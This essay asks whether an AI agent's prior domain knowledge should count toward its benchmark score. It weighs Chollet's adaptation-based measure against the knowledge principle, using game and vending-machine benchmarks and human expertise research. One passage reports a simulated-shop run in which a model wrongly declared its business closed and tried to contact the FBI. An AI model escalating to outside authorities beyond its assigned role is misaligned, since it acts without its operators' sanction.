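# Should prior domain knowledge count as part of an AI agent's capability?

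## What is the dispute about?

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. Software called the harness shows the model the state of a task, the model picks an action, and the harness carries it out. This repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out. Researchers often judge an agent's capability by giving it one long task and looking only at the final result, such as how far it got in a video game or how much money its simulated shop had in the bank after a year.

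Language models train on the large amount that people have written about games and shopkeeping. An agent starting a Pokémon game has very likely been trained on guides, wikis and forum threads about it. Some researchers think this undermines the agent's score, much as seeing an exam in advance would undermine a student's. Others reply that employers want people who already know the trade, so an agent's prior knowledge should count towards its score. Both sides can accept the same score for the same run and still disagree about what capability the agent has shown.

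### Scoring by outcome

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) splits the opening of Pokémon Emerald into fifteen milestones, from the player's home town to victory over the first "gym leader", one of the game's bosses. An agent's score is the share of milestones it reaches, and agents that reach all of them are ranked by how quickly they finish. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) scores Super Mario Bros. by how far along the level Mario gets before the run ends.

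Benchmarks that use money as the score work the same way. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agents emailed wholesalers, restocked the machine and set prices, and their score was their net worth at the end, including unsold stock. A successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark, its one headline figure is the final money balance, averaged over five runs.

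Scoring an agent by its bank balance is appealing because the balance is hard to dispute and nobody has to grade the agent's reasoning. But the balance depends on at least four things: what the agent knew beforehand, how well it plans and keeps to a plan over thousands of steps, what it learns during the run, and luck.

Two runs of one model show how hard it is to separate the effect of prior knowledge from other influences on performance. In one run of Backlund and Petersson's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, tracked its stock and average daily sales, and identified from its own figures that it sold more at weekends. A shopkeeper might have assumed this from the first day, and the final balance wouldn't show whether the model had found the pattern in its sales or in its training. In another run it mistakenly treated its orders as delivered, failed to stock the machine,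 declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee was still charged. Over five runs its average net worth was $2,218 and its lowest was $476, less than it started with. The model's training was the same for every run, so prior knowledge alone can't explain the spread. Lapses in coherence probably explain much of it, and chance some of the rest.

Chance is built into these tests. The vending simulation adds random noise to each day's sales, and Pokémon battles depend partly on random numbers. On the Pokémon Emerald route, with the harness held constant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 6 hours 25 minutes in its fastest run and 20 hours 45 minutes in its slowest. Averaging helps because the random error of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of independent runs, so five runs cut it by a factor of about 2.2. It doesn't separate the other three ingredients, though,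 and many evaluators don't even account for chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Prior knowledge and other abilities also don't contribute separately to an agent's score. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of browser adventure games, checked whether two models already knew particular situations from the games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of it. GPT-4o gave contaminated or hallucinated answers to three of the ten questions, and in one case it knew what the game required but failed to do it in play. It was also the weaker player. Ten questions are thin evidence, but it is plausible that a fact about a game helps an agent far more if the agent can act on it. Removing the effect of knowledge therefore requires a test in which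 the knowledge doesn't help, because nobody can do it by subtracting a fixed number of points from a finished score.

The harness, the software around the model, can also supply knowledge. Karten and colleagues' baseline system gives the model tools for finding routes and looking up knowledge. They complain that earlier Pokémon runs by Claude, Gemini and GPT models used different games and different harnesses, which made it impossible to tell whether the results came from the model, the harness or some built-in assumption.

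### Three layers of knowledge

"Prior knowledge" covers very different things, as one obstacle from the first Pokémon games illustrates. A thirsty guard blocks the way into a city until the player brings him a drink.

The most specific layer is walkthrough knowledge, such as knowing that a particular guard wants a drink and will accept a soda from a certain shop. This knowledge is very useful when it fits the game exactly, but it can mislead when it nearly fits. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro expected to need tea when the version it was playing required soda. A later remake requires tea.

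The layer below the walkthrough is knowledge of the genre's conventions. For example, towns have healing centres, a character blocking the only road usually wants something, and somebody nearby usually hints at what it is. A player with only this layer has never heard of the soda but knows to visit the shops and talk to people.

The bottom layer consists of what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that the guard still exists when he scrolls off the screen, that the player can't walk through him, and that he acts with some purpose. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on a competition in abstract puzzle-solving, children typically acquire such assumptions before the age of four, and all humans share them. The same foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of unfamiliar games for testing agents, is designed to rely on this layer alone. Its designers allow persistent objects,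 basic geometry, intuitive physics and the recognition that some things pursue goals. They rule out letters, numbers, pictures of keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go".

The ban on keys excludes a kind of knowledge that human players rely on. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small platform game in which the player must fetch a key and then reach a door, and gave each version of it to 120 people. With ordinary graphics, people took 1.8 minutes on average, and nearly all of them went for the key first. When plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures, the average rose to 4.3 minutes, and only 42 of the 120 reached the key before the door. When decoy blocks also hid which spots were objects, it rose to 7.7 minutes. A version that masked every visual cue the experimenters had studied took about 20 minutes,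 and many players gave up. General assumptions, such as which things are objects, mattered more than specific ones, such as what a key is for, and people who could use neither did badly at a game they would otherwise find easy. Nobody in the dispute, then, asks for an agent with no prior knowledge, and the disagreement is about how much to remove.

Knowledge about running a shop has the same layers. The top layer is the facts of one particular simulation. Backlund and Petersson's paper describes how its simulated customers behave. Each product has a reference price and a sensitivity to price, demand shifts with the weekday, month and weather, and a machine with too many different products can lose up to half its sales. A model trained on the paper could have all this information before the simulation starts. The middle layer is knowledge of the trade, such as that higher prices sell fewer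 cans or that cold drinks sell well in June. The bottom layer includes the facts that stock stays in the storeroom until somebody takes it and that suppliers have their own aims.

A real shop differs from the game in the top layer of knowledge. A famous game has a public walkthrough, but the equivalent for a real business is local knowledge, such as which supplier delivers late or which customer never pays on time. Most of that knowledge is not in any text a model could have trained on.

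### What the score is supposed to measure

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety and the ability to plan experiments are both constructs. Testers can sometimes do without one. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the score on the block test predicts something the employer does care about. If the test is a work sample, a piece of the job itself, the employer may care directly about the behaviour being tested.

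Few people need an agent that wins at Pokémon, so its score is useful mainly as a measure of some other ability. Most of the dispute is over whether that ability should be adaptation or deployable competence. Adaptation means working out an unfamiliar situation by interacting with it, and then acting well in it. Deployable competence means getting a task done in the field where the agent will work, by any legitimate means, including using what it already knows.

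Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports conclusions about the construct being measured. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick (1995) argued that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. He described two threats to it: construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, and construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow and leaves out part of the construct. He thought that both occur in every assessment.

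Irrelevant variance can raise a score as well as lower it. Messick's example is a sight-reading exam that happens to use a piece the musician has practiced for years. The performance will be excellent, but the examiners will learn almost nothing about the musician's sight-reading. Messick called this construct-irrelevant easiness. A Pokémon player who has memorized the walkthrough looks like a clear case of it, if the test is meant to measure adaptation.

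Messick also saw that whether an influence counts as an error depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose that a test of subject knowledge demands a lot of reading, so that poor readers lose marks. The reading demand is an error if the test is meant to measure only subject knowledge, but it belongs in the test if the aim is to predict success in a job that requires both. The same is true of an agent's knowledge of its field. Leaving that knowledge in adds irrelevant variance if the construct is adaptation, whereas taking it out makes the test underrepresent the construct if the construct is deployable competence. Each camp in effect accuses the other of one of Messick's two errors, and each is right given its own construct.

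Benchmark designers often don't specify exactly what they are measuring, which makes this kind of dispute hard to settle. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the review of 445 benchmarks behind the 16% figure above, borrows construct validity from psychology and treats it as key for abstract abilities such as reasoning. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, cites the review's finding that more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured, or none at all.

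### Leaked answers and domain knowledge

"Contamination" sounds like a plain fact about training data. It is partly a verdict, since knowledge can only contaminate a measurement of something else.

Leakage of test answers is an error under both constructs, because an agent that has memorised the solutions to one test has gained nothing it could use at work, unless the work consists of the same items. Cases where the agent has seen only similar material are harder to judge. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, apply the word "leakage" to three levels of exposure: exact copies of test items, paraphrases of them, and different items from the same source, such as the other half of the same benchmark. They fine-tuned small models on leaked items to measure how much each level raises scores. For a Mistral model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic and professional subjects,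 exact copies raised accuracy from 45% to 89% and paraphrases from 43% to 88%, while different questions from the same source raised it only from 41% to 48%. The effect of this third level evidently depends on the test. On TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, it raised the model's score from 27% to 86%, presumably because the questions have so much in common.

Even the widest of these levels is much narrower than knowing a field. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) consider a broader case, where developers use knowledge of the evaluation tasks when they train a model. They say that this, unlike leakage, is not malpractice. It still confounds comparisons, because a model whose developers prepared it for the task may beat one whose developers didn't.

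Games make it even harder to separate knowledge of a domain from knowledge of the test. Because models might remember the first Mario level, *lmgame-Bench* asked them to put shuffled frames of it in order. It treated recall of upcoming frames as contamination, but not knowledge that a brick with a question mark may hold a mushroom. This separates memory of a particular level from general knowledge of the genre, but the distinction is harder to make in Pokémon. Unlike a history textbook, which doesn't contain the exam, a guide to Pokémon Emerald describes the domain and gives away the test at the same time. Karten and colleagues grant that models have trained on plenty of Pokémon lore, including damage formulas and competitive tier lists, but argue that turning it into thousands of good decisions with incomplete information is very different from the retrieval that contamination usually rewards.

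### Subtract it, count it, or ask what the score is for

Those who would exclude prior knowledge want to know how an agent handles tasks that its knowledge doesn't cover. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, defined general intelligence in 2019 in terms of how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On that definition, a skill the agent already has is not evidence that it can acquire new ones. Their solution is to test agents on unfamiliar tasks, where core knowledge is the only prior knowledge any test-taker may use.

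People who would count prior domain knowledge as part of an agent's capability care about what the agent gets done. Knowing a field is most of what makes a professional useful, and the idea that competence comes mainly from such knowledge has a long history in AI, where it is called the knowledge principle. On this view, a measure of capability should exclude only leaked answers and count all other prior knowledge, however the agent acquired it.

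A third position is that the right answer depends on how the score will be used. The education researcher Shepard (2016) wrote that validation should examine a test for particular uses, in keeping with the purpose it was designed for. A company that wants an agent to run its purchasing next month may need a different score from a forecaster who wants to know when agents will manage without human help, including in places that nobody has written about.

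## Why subtract prior knowledge from a score?

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues for excluding prior knowledge because developers can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data. Neither method necessarily makes the system better at other tasks, so a high score on one task is weak evidence of how well the system will handle a new one.

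His extreme case is a lookup table that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, with a good move for each. In a new situation, it copies the move for the most similar stored one. Given a dense enough sample of the game, the table would play well, but it would be useless at any other game.

In the 1970s many researchers thought a machine would need the planning and learning abilities people use in chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without most of them, and it was useful only for similar board games. The researchers had relied on an inference that works for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn it can probably learn other difficult things. This inference may not hold for a machine, because its skill may come from knowledge its builders put into it.

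Skill gained through extensive training can be brittle even within one game. After training on 45,000 years of play, OpenAI Five beat top human players at a version of the video game Dota 2 with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet accepts measuring skill when the task itself is the goal. Somebody who only wants a chess machine should measure its chess. His argument applies when the system will face situations that its developers did not plan for. Part of his 2019 paper is out of date. He thought that the neural networks of the time could only handle situations close to their training data, but *ARC-AGI-3*, from his own foundation, now credits reasoning models with some ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks. Even so, a good result in a well-documented game doesn't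 show how much of that ability the agent used.

### The formula

Chollet's remedy was to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalize from one to the other. In simplified notation, his formula is:

I = average over tasks of ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)

The scope is the set of tasks included in the average, which are those the evaluator values and the system can learn to do well enough. For each task, θ is the skill level that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching that level. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training with its situations, responses and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the system solves the task, so systems that learn unreliably score lower.

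The remaining terms are amounts of information. In algorithmic information theory, the complexity of an object, H, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Here, S is the shortest program that solves the task, and A is the whole agent before it starts to practise. H(S given A) is the length of the shortest program that produces S with A as an input, so it is small if A already contains most of S.

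Priors are the share of the solution that the agent contains at the start:

P = (H(S) − H(S given A)) / H(S)

An agent with no useful knowledge has a P of 0, and an agent that already contains the full solution has a P of 1. Only knowledge relevant to the task counts, so storing Shakespeare's plays would barely lower a chess program's score.

Experience, E, is the relevant new information the agent meets during practice, summed over all the steps and divided by H(S). If a quick learner gets everything from the first ten steps, later steps don't count against it, whereas a slow learner that needs a hundred steps to get the same information has all hundred counted.

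Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that remains after both of these:

GD = H(S given A and T) / H(S)

T is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. Chollet describes GD as the fraction of the solution that training explains, but his equation gives the fraction still unexplained. He must have meant the equation, since he says a task has zero difficulty if the simplest behaviour that worked in training also works in the test.

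### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the solution to a game is 100 bits long, that each agent is certain to reach the same skill, and that ω and θ are both 1. Suppose also that T contains exactly the bits that practice supplied. A veteran starts with 80 of the 100 bits, picks up 10 in practice and works out the last 10. A newcomer starts with 10, picks up 40 in practice and works out the last 50.

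| Agent | Known at the start (P) | From practice (E) | Left to work out (GD) | Rating: GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Newcomer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Newcomer with twice the practice | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

All three would get the same outcome score. Under Chollet's formula, the veteran's knowledge lowers its rating in two ways. It raises the denominator from the newcomer's 0.5 to 0.9, which alone would lower the rating from the newcomer's 1.00 to 0.56. It also leaves the veteran less to work out, which reduces the numerator and brings the rating down to 0.11.

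In the last row, a newcomer that makes up for its lack of knowledge entirely through practice gets the same rating as the veteran, because the formula penalizes a bit of prior knowledge exactly as much as a bit of practice. Prior knowledge lowers an agent's rating only relative to an agent that reached the same skill with less total information.

An agent that starts with the complete solution to a task has nothing left to work out, so its rating on that task is zero, however well it plays. An agent that had memorized a full Pokémon walkthrough and could carry it out would come close to this. It might still be excellent at unfamiliar games, so the sensible reading of a zero is that the task gave the agent no chance to show adaptation. Chollet's average would still include the zero.

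*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that Chollet's definition assumes a constant rate of learning. Chollet partly avoids this problem by comparing agents at a fixed level of skill, but the choice of level can then decide the winner, since an agent that learns the basics quickly and then stalls will win at a low threshold and lose at a high one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, holds that efficient skill acquisition is one manifestation of intelligence and probably not the whole of it. The case for subtracting knowledge requires only this weaker claim, and Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only correct one.

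### Why nobody can calculate it

Nobody can fill in that table for a real agent. Knowing a solution's complexity requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general procedure can tell whether a program will eventually produce the solution or run forever. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) calls an older measure of intelligence that relies on the same notion of complexity "practically uncomputable". Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, but P is the difference between two complexities, and upper limits on both don't determine the difference.

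Even a rough estimate would be hard. For a language model, A is billions of numerical weights, and S is the shortest program that could finish Pokémon or run a shop well, which nobody has written. Researchers can substitute cruder quantities, and *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) notes that the terms can be quantified in different ways, but different substitutes could rank the same agents differently.

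Chollet conceded that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He recommended comparing only systems that start with sufficiently similar priors, so that the evaluator can ignore the term for priors, P, and compare how much experience each system needed. In practice, subtracting knowledge means choosing test-takers and tasks so that prior knowledge gives no test-taker an advantage.

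### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a related proposal about how to build models. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that training on internet text does two separate things: it fills a model with knowledge, and it builds the internal procedures that let the model learn from its context and solve problems. He wants researchers to find ways to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures. He calls what would be left the "cognitive core", an "intelligent entity that is stripped from knowledge".

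Agents are bad at situations unlike anything on the internet, and he suspects they would do better there if they couldn't rely on memory. He points out that people are poor at memorizing, which forces them to look for general patterns, whereas a language model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice in training. He would like models to have "less memory so that they have to look things up". He also thinks the core could be small, because most of a large model's capacity goes on "memory work instead of cognitive work", which he blames on the average internet document being garbage. He guesses that in twenty years a model with a billion parameters, about a thousandth of the size he gave for leading models, could hold a productive conversation and would know when it needed to check a fact.

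Chollet's argument assumes only that knowledge hides how well a system adapts. Karpathy goes further and suspects that knowledge makes it adapt worse. If he is right, a benchmark that rewards recall could favour models that will struggle with something new. But he offered this as a hunch, and he also told Patel that a practical model should keep some basic knowledge, because a model that has to look everything up can't think in its head.

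The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, accepts that storing less information would lower computing costs but doubts that knowledge is a hindrance. He also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate knowledge from intelligence. He writes that a version of himself with equal raw ability but far less knowledge would "effectively be kind of dumb".

Some experimental evidence bears on whether the two can be separated. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split the weights of a seven-billion-parameter language model into components and estimated how much each one affects the model's prediction errors across a large sample of text. Components that many different texts rely on have a steady effect. The researchers removed the components that serve only to recite particular passages, which have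 very little effect on average.

The edited model recited much less of its training data. It also got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but it could still answer factual questions when given the relevant text and still reason logically, in some cases slightly better than before. This is encouraging for Karpathy, who wants roughly this kind of model, one that reasons and looks things up. The loss of arithmetic is less encouraging, because most people would call arithmetic a skill, yet in this model it seems to depend on the same specialized parts as facts do. Merullo and colleagues also didn't test whether the edited model adapts better to an unfamiliar environment, which is the gain Karpathy most wants.

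Karpathy's view of agents changed quickly after the interview. By March 2026, he had largely stopped writing code by hand and left most of it to agents, according to *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Those agents ran on ordinary models with all their knowledge intact. This is some evidence that knowledge isn't a serious handicap in practice, but only for programming, which is one of the best-documented trades.

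### Nobody starts from nothing

The main objection to subtracting priors is that every agent has them, and an agent without any could hardly learn. Chollet agrees, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A learner can beat chance only by making assumptions that suit the problems it faces.

Dubey and colleagues showed how much people depend on such assumptions. The fully masked version of their platform game took people about twenty minutes instead of two, and the average number of deaths rose from 3.3 to 40. Players moved almost at random, although the layout, gravity and controls were unchanged. The experimenters then built a harder version that also had reversed gravity and scrambled keys. Although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times, they found this one extremely hard to finish.

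These results cast some doubt on the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that human reasoning, unlike that of current models, is not bound by domain knowledge. When only the meaning of the pictures was removed, so that players couldn't tell a key from a spike, they took more than twice as long as players of the original game. Different people played each version, but the groups were large and the underlying game was identical, so the missing knowledge probably explains most of the delay. It seems people can usually still find a solution without specific knowledge, but they need more time.

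Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning program that had no knowledge of the world, using a smaller game. It took about four million actions, whether the graphics were ordinary or redrawn to remove their meaning. People took about 3,000 actions with the ordinary graphics and 6,500 with the redrawn ones. Even this program wasn't completely blank, which fits the objection that no agent can be. When the experimenters made objects that behave alike look different, it needed nearly twice as many actions as before. They attributed this to the design of its neural network, which has a built-in assumption that similar-looking things are similar.

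Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, thirty people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the goal was to reach the princess, and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The experimenters designed the game to mislead people, so it can't show how often prior knowledge does harm, but it is a human example of the problem Karpathy suspects in models.

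### Can a person and a model start level?

Chollet's reply to the objection is to equalize priors between test-takers rather than try to abolish them. A test should list every prior it assumes, and its tasks should need no others. For comparisons with humans he chose core knowledge, which excludes games such as chess that somebody might have practised. He exempts knowledge of how to learn, because that is the intelligence he wants to measure. His formula still counts such knowledge, since P includes anything in the starting agent that shortens the route to a solution. He also admits that the line between knowledge of how to learn and other priors is partly subjective.

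Chollet wrote that AI systems with more extensive priors than a test assumes should not take it. Applied strictly, this would exclude every model trained on the web and rule out the comparison people most want to make. The practical way around this is to use tasks that nothing on the web helps with, since only relevant knowledge counts. A model that has read the whole web then starts no further ahead than a person who hasn't.

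It has been difficult to design tests where knowledge from the web doesn't help. Chollet's original ARC puzzles show coloured grids, which models receive as arrays of numbers. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, its prompt didn't mention ARC or which number stood for which colour, but the model still used the correct colours in its reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a lot of ARC material. It also describes how a developer could get the same advantage without seeing any secret test items, by having a model invent similar puzzles, checking the solutions automatically and training on millions of them. Publishing a test of adaptation helps create the prior knowledge that test-takers are supposed to lack, so the foundation now tries to make its hidden tasks unlike its public ones.

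People also have advantages that models lack. A person looking at a coloured grid sees objects at once, using the visual assumptions that core knowledge provides, while a model given rows of digits first has to work out the shapes. Adults also know a lot about games in general. Dubey and colleagues mention the expectations that games have goals and that moving up and to the right usually means progress. Adults keep this knowledge even when an evaluator bans keys and arrows from the screen.

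Another approach is to control the model's training data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation on web data. In an early experiment with pairs of models like these, they showed each model a few example programs in Python, a language created decades after 1930, and gave it a hundred attempts at each new problem. The models trained on old text did far worse. Their only correct answers were one-line programs or small edits to the examples, such as changing a plus to a minus to turn an encoding function into a decoding one.

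The gap suggests that much of a modern model's coding skill comes from having read code, but it isn't a clean measure of how much. Text scanned from old books is full of errors, and Levine and colleagues found that models learn from conventional scans only 30% as efficiently as from human transcriptions, or 70% after some cleaning. The model also knew of the United Nations, so some later knowledge had leaked in. Even researchers who build both models therefore can't change the knowledge while holding everything else constant. Matching a model to a person is harder still, because nobody controls what the person has learned.

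Rough equality is probably the most that evaluators can get, and pursuing it limits which tasks they can use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grants that high scores on familiar tasks don't show that a system can handle an unfamiliar structure, and considers this the best defence of Chollet's approach. It also warns that a test built tightly around one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. The more learned knowledge a designer removes, the fewer kinds of task are left, and the remaining tasks include almost no paid work. Chollet's own requirements for a good benchmark include checking how well success on it predicts success at a range of real-world tasks.

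## Why count prior knowledge as capability?

The case for counting prior knowledge is decades older than language models. In the 1960s, Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford built Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Years of experiments convinced Feigenbaum that Dendral's power came from the knowledge of chemistry built into it, although most AI researchers at the time expected a program's power to come from its methods of reasoning.

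One of Dendral's problems was to work out how 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom might fit together in a molecule. Feigenbaum and Lenat, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), show how the number of possible structures fell as the program received more kinds of knowledge:

| Knowledge added | Structures left to consider |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
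| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemical principles | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading magnetic resonance data | 1 |

A program without this knowledge would have had to search about 43 million times faster to keep up.

Lenat and Feigenbaum derived the knowledge principle from cases like this. According to the principle, a system performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". This knowledge includes the methods and rules of thumb of its field as well as the facts. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought of knowledge as search that somebody has already done. For example, most people know about electricity without having flown a kite in a thunderstorm, and would gain little by repeating the experiment.

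They also defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution among what looks like an immense number of possibilities. Dendral meets that definition, even though people gave it nearly everything it knew. Chollet's formula would rate Dendral close to zero because people supplied that knowledge.

### What expert systems showed

Programs that apply a specialist's knowledge in this way became known as expert systems. Two of the best known were Mycin, which gave medical advice, and R1, which the computer maker DEC began using in 1981. Both reasoned very simply, by working exhaustively through lists of if-then rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that for many useful tasks, 50 to 1,000 such rules were enough to match an ordinary practitioner, and that about as many again would take a program much of the way to expert level. By 1987 there were thousands of these systems, in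 fields from geology to financial services. This is good evidence that a program can do skilled work in a narrow field with a lot of knowledge and only simple reasoning.

Relying on specific knowledge also made these systems brittle. They performed well up to the limits of what they knew, but beyond those limits, Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote, they "fall off precipitously to levels of ultimate incompetence". A program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that an old car with reddish spots had measles. In another of their examples, if somebody accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people would realize that the machine can still handle large parts but that small ones might fall through. A factory scheduling program that represents the machine only as available or unavailable can't work this out.

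Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that people facing an unfamiliar problem fall back on more general knowledge, an idea they called the Breadth Hypothesis. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, experience with the manufacturer's other products, or the common-sense trick of switching it off and on again, and might even draw an analogy with the last time the car broke down. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that machines needed the same broad knowledge, and that people would have to enter it by hand before machines could learn much for themselves. Cyc was Lenat's project to do this. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had taken a person-century of work and that its builders had written about a million common-sense rules.

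Language models have largely vindicated Lenat and Feigenbaum's emphasis on broad knowledge, but not their method of acquiring it. In 1987, they listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among wishes that would not come true. Big neural networks have since learned from text much of the common sense that Cyc's builders were entering by hand, and a modern model is unlikely to make mistakes like diagnosing a car with measles.

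They also concluded that a system that knows little will learn slowly. Their evidence was that Lenat's early learning programs, AM and Eurisko, had stalled because they started with too little knowledge. If they were right, a test that takes away an agent's knowledge may also take away some of its ability to learn. But like Chollet, they didn't accept every success as evidence of intelligence. Another of Lenat's programs, PUP5, was bound to produce the one result he had built it to produce, and they wrote that they had learned nothing about intelligence from it.

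### Chess masters and random boards

Human experts also depend on specific knowledge, and the classic evidence comes from chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but better ones. He also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After looking for five seconds at a middle-game position with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master lost this advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. Chase and Simon concluded that the master had an ordinary short-term memory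 but saw the board in familiar groups of four or five pieces, which they called chunks.

The master's advantage came from knowing how chess positions usually look, and he didn't need to have seen a position before. In a further test, he recognized four of nine positions from published games but recalled those only slightly better than the others (83% against 79%). His knowledge was closer to knowing the conventions of a video game genre than to having memorized a walkthrough.

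Three players are a tiny sample, and later work corrected part of the result. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 sets of results and found that the strongest players recalled random boards better than the weakest in 12 of them. The difference was small. An extra 400 points on chess's Elo rating scale went with recalling about one more piece from a random board, compared with about five from a real one. A likely reason for the advantage is that some familiar chunks turn up on random boards by chance. The pattern also appears outside chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined studies from areas including music, programming and sport, and found a correlation of 0.41 between expertise and recall of scrambled material,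 or 0.29 after allowing for weak results that probably went unpublished.

Knowledge seems to matter for playing chess well, as well as for remembering positions. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), expert players solved problems from openings they specialized in and from openings they didn't. In their own openings, they performed like players one standard deviation stronger. Since the same people did both sets of problems, differences in general ability can't explain the gap. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes a study of student novices in which memory for real positions explained 35% of the differences in estimated playing strength. Adding a test of working memory didn't explain significantly more.

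General ability is still relevant, though. In *Checking the “Academic Selection” argument*, Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues (2017) found that chess players outscore non-players on cognitive skills related to intelligence. This comparison can't show whether cleverer people take up chess or playing chess improves their scores.

Expert human reasoning depends heavily on knowledge. Even a strong chess player reasons noticeably worse outside a favourite opening. The chess results, like Dubey and colleagues' masked games, cast doubt on the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that domain knowledge doesn't bind human reasoning. The paper contrasts people with reasoning models, which it says can automate a domain only if the underlying model knows enough about it and the domain provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct.

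People usually finished the masked games eventually, and if models can't do the same without prior knowledge, that is a real difference. But it isn't a reason to leave knowledge out of a measure of expertise.

### What hiring tests can and can't tell us

Employers face a version of this question, since they can test applicants on general reasoning or on job knowledge. Psychologists measure a hiring test's validity by how well scores correlate with later job performance. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) reviewed 85 years of research and put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.51 and that of job knowledge tests at 0.48.

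Sackett and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered both figures and reversed their order, to 0.31 for cognitive ability and 0.40 for job knowledge. Researchers can observe the job performance only of people who were hired, and those people's test scores may vary less than all applicants' scores, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Earlier reviews had adjusted their figures upward for this, but Sackett and colleagues argued that the adjustments were often much too large. Squaring the new correlations shows that job knowledge accounts for about 16% of the variation in performance and cognitive ability for about 10%, so an employer can't predict performance very well from either test alone.

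Ability and job knowledge also aren't independent predictors. Path models estimate how far one variable acts through another, and those that Schmidt and Hunter relied on suggest that ability improves performance largely through job knowledge. More able people learn more about the job, and learn it faster, which makes them better at it. Ability also has a smaller direct effect. A hiring test that excluded everything applicants knew about the job would therefore miss the main way their ability helps them.

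There are good reasons to doubt that these figures apply to AI agents. Everyone has limited time to learn, so a person who knows a lot about accounting is probably quick at learning it or has practised it for years. A test of that person's knowledge therefore also indirectly measures learning speed and experience. A model may know a lot about accounting because its developer collected more textbooks and paid for more computation. The same test score is then much weaker evidence of how well the model would learn something new, and no evidence of practical experience.

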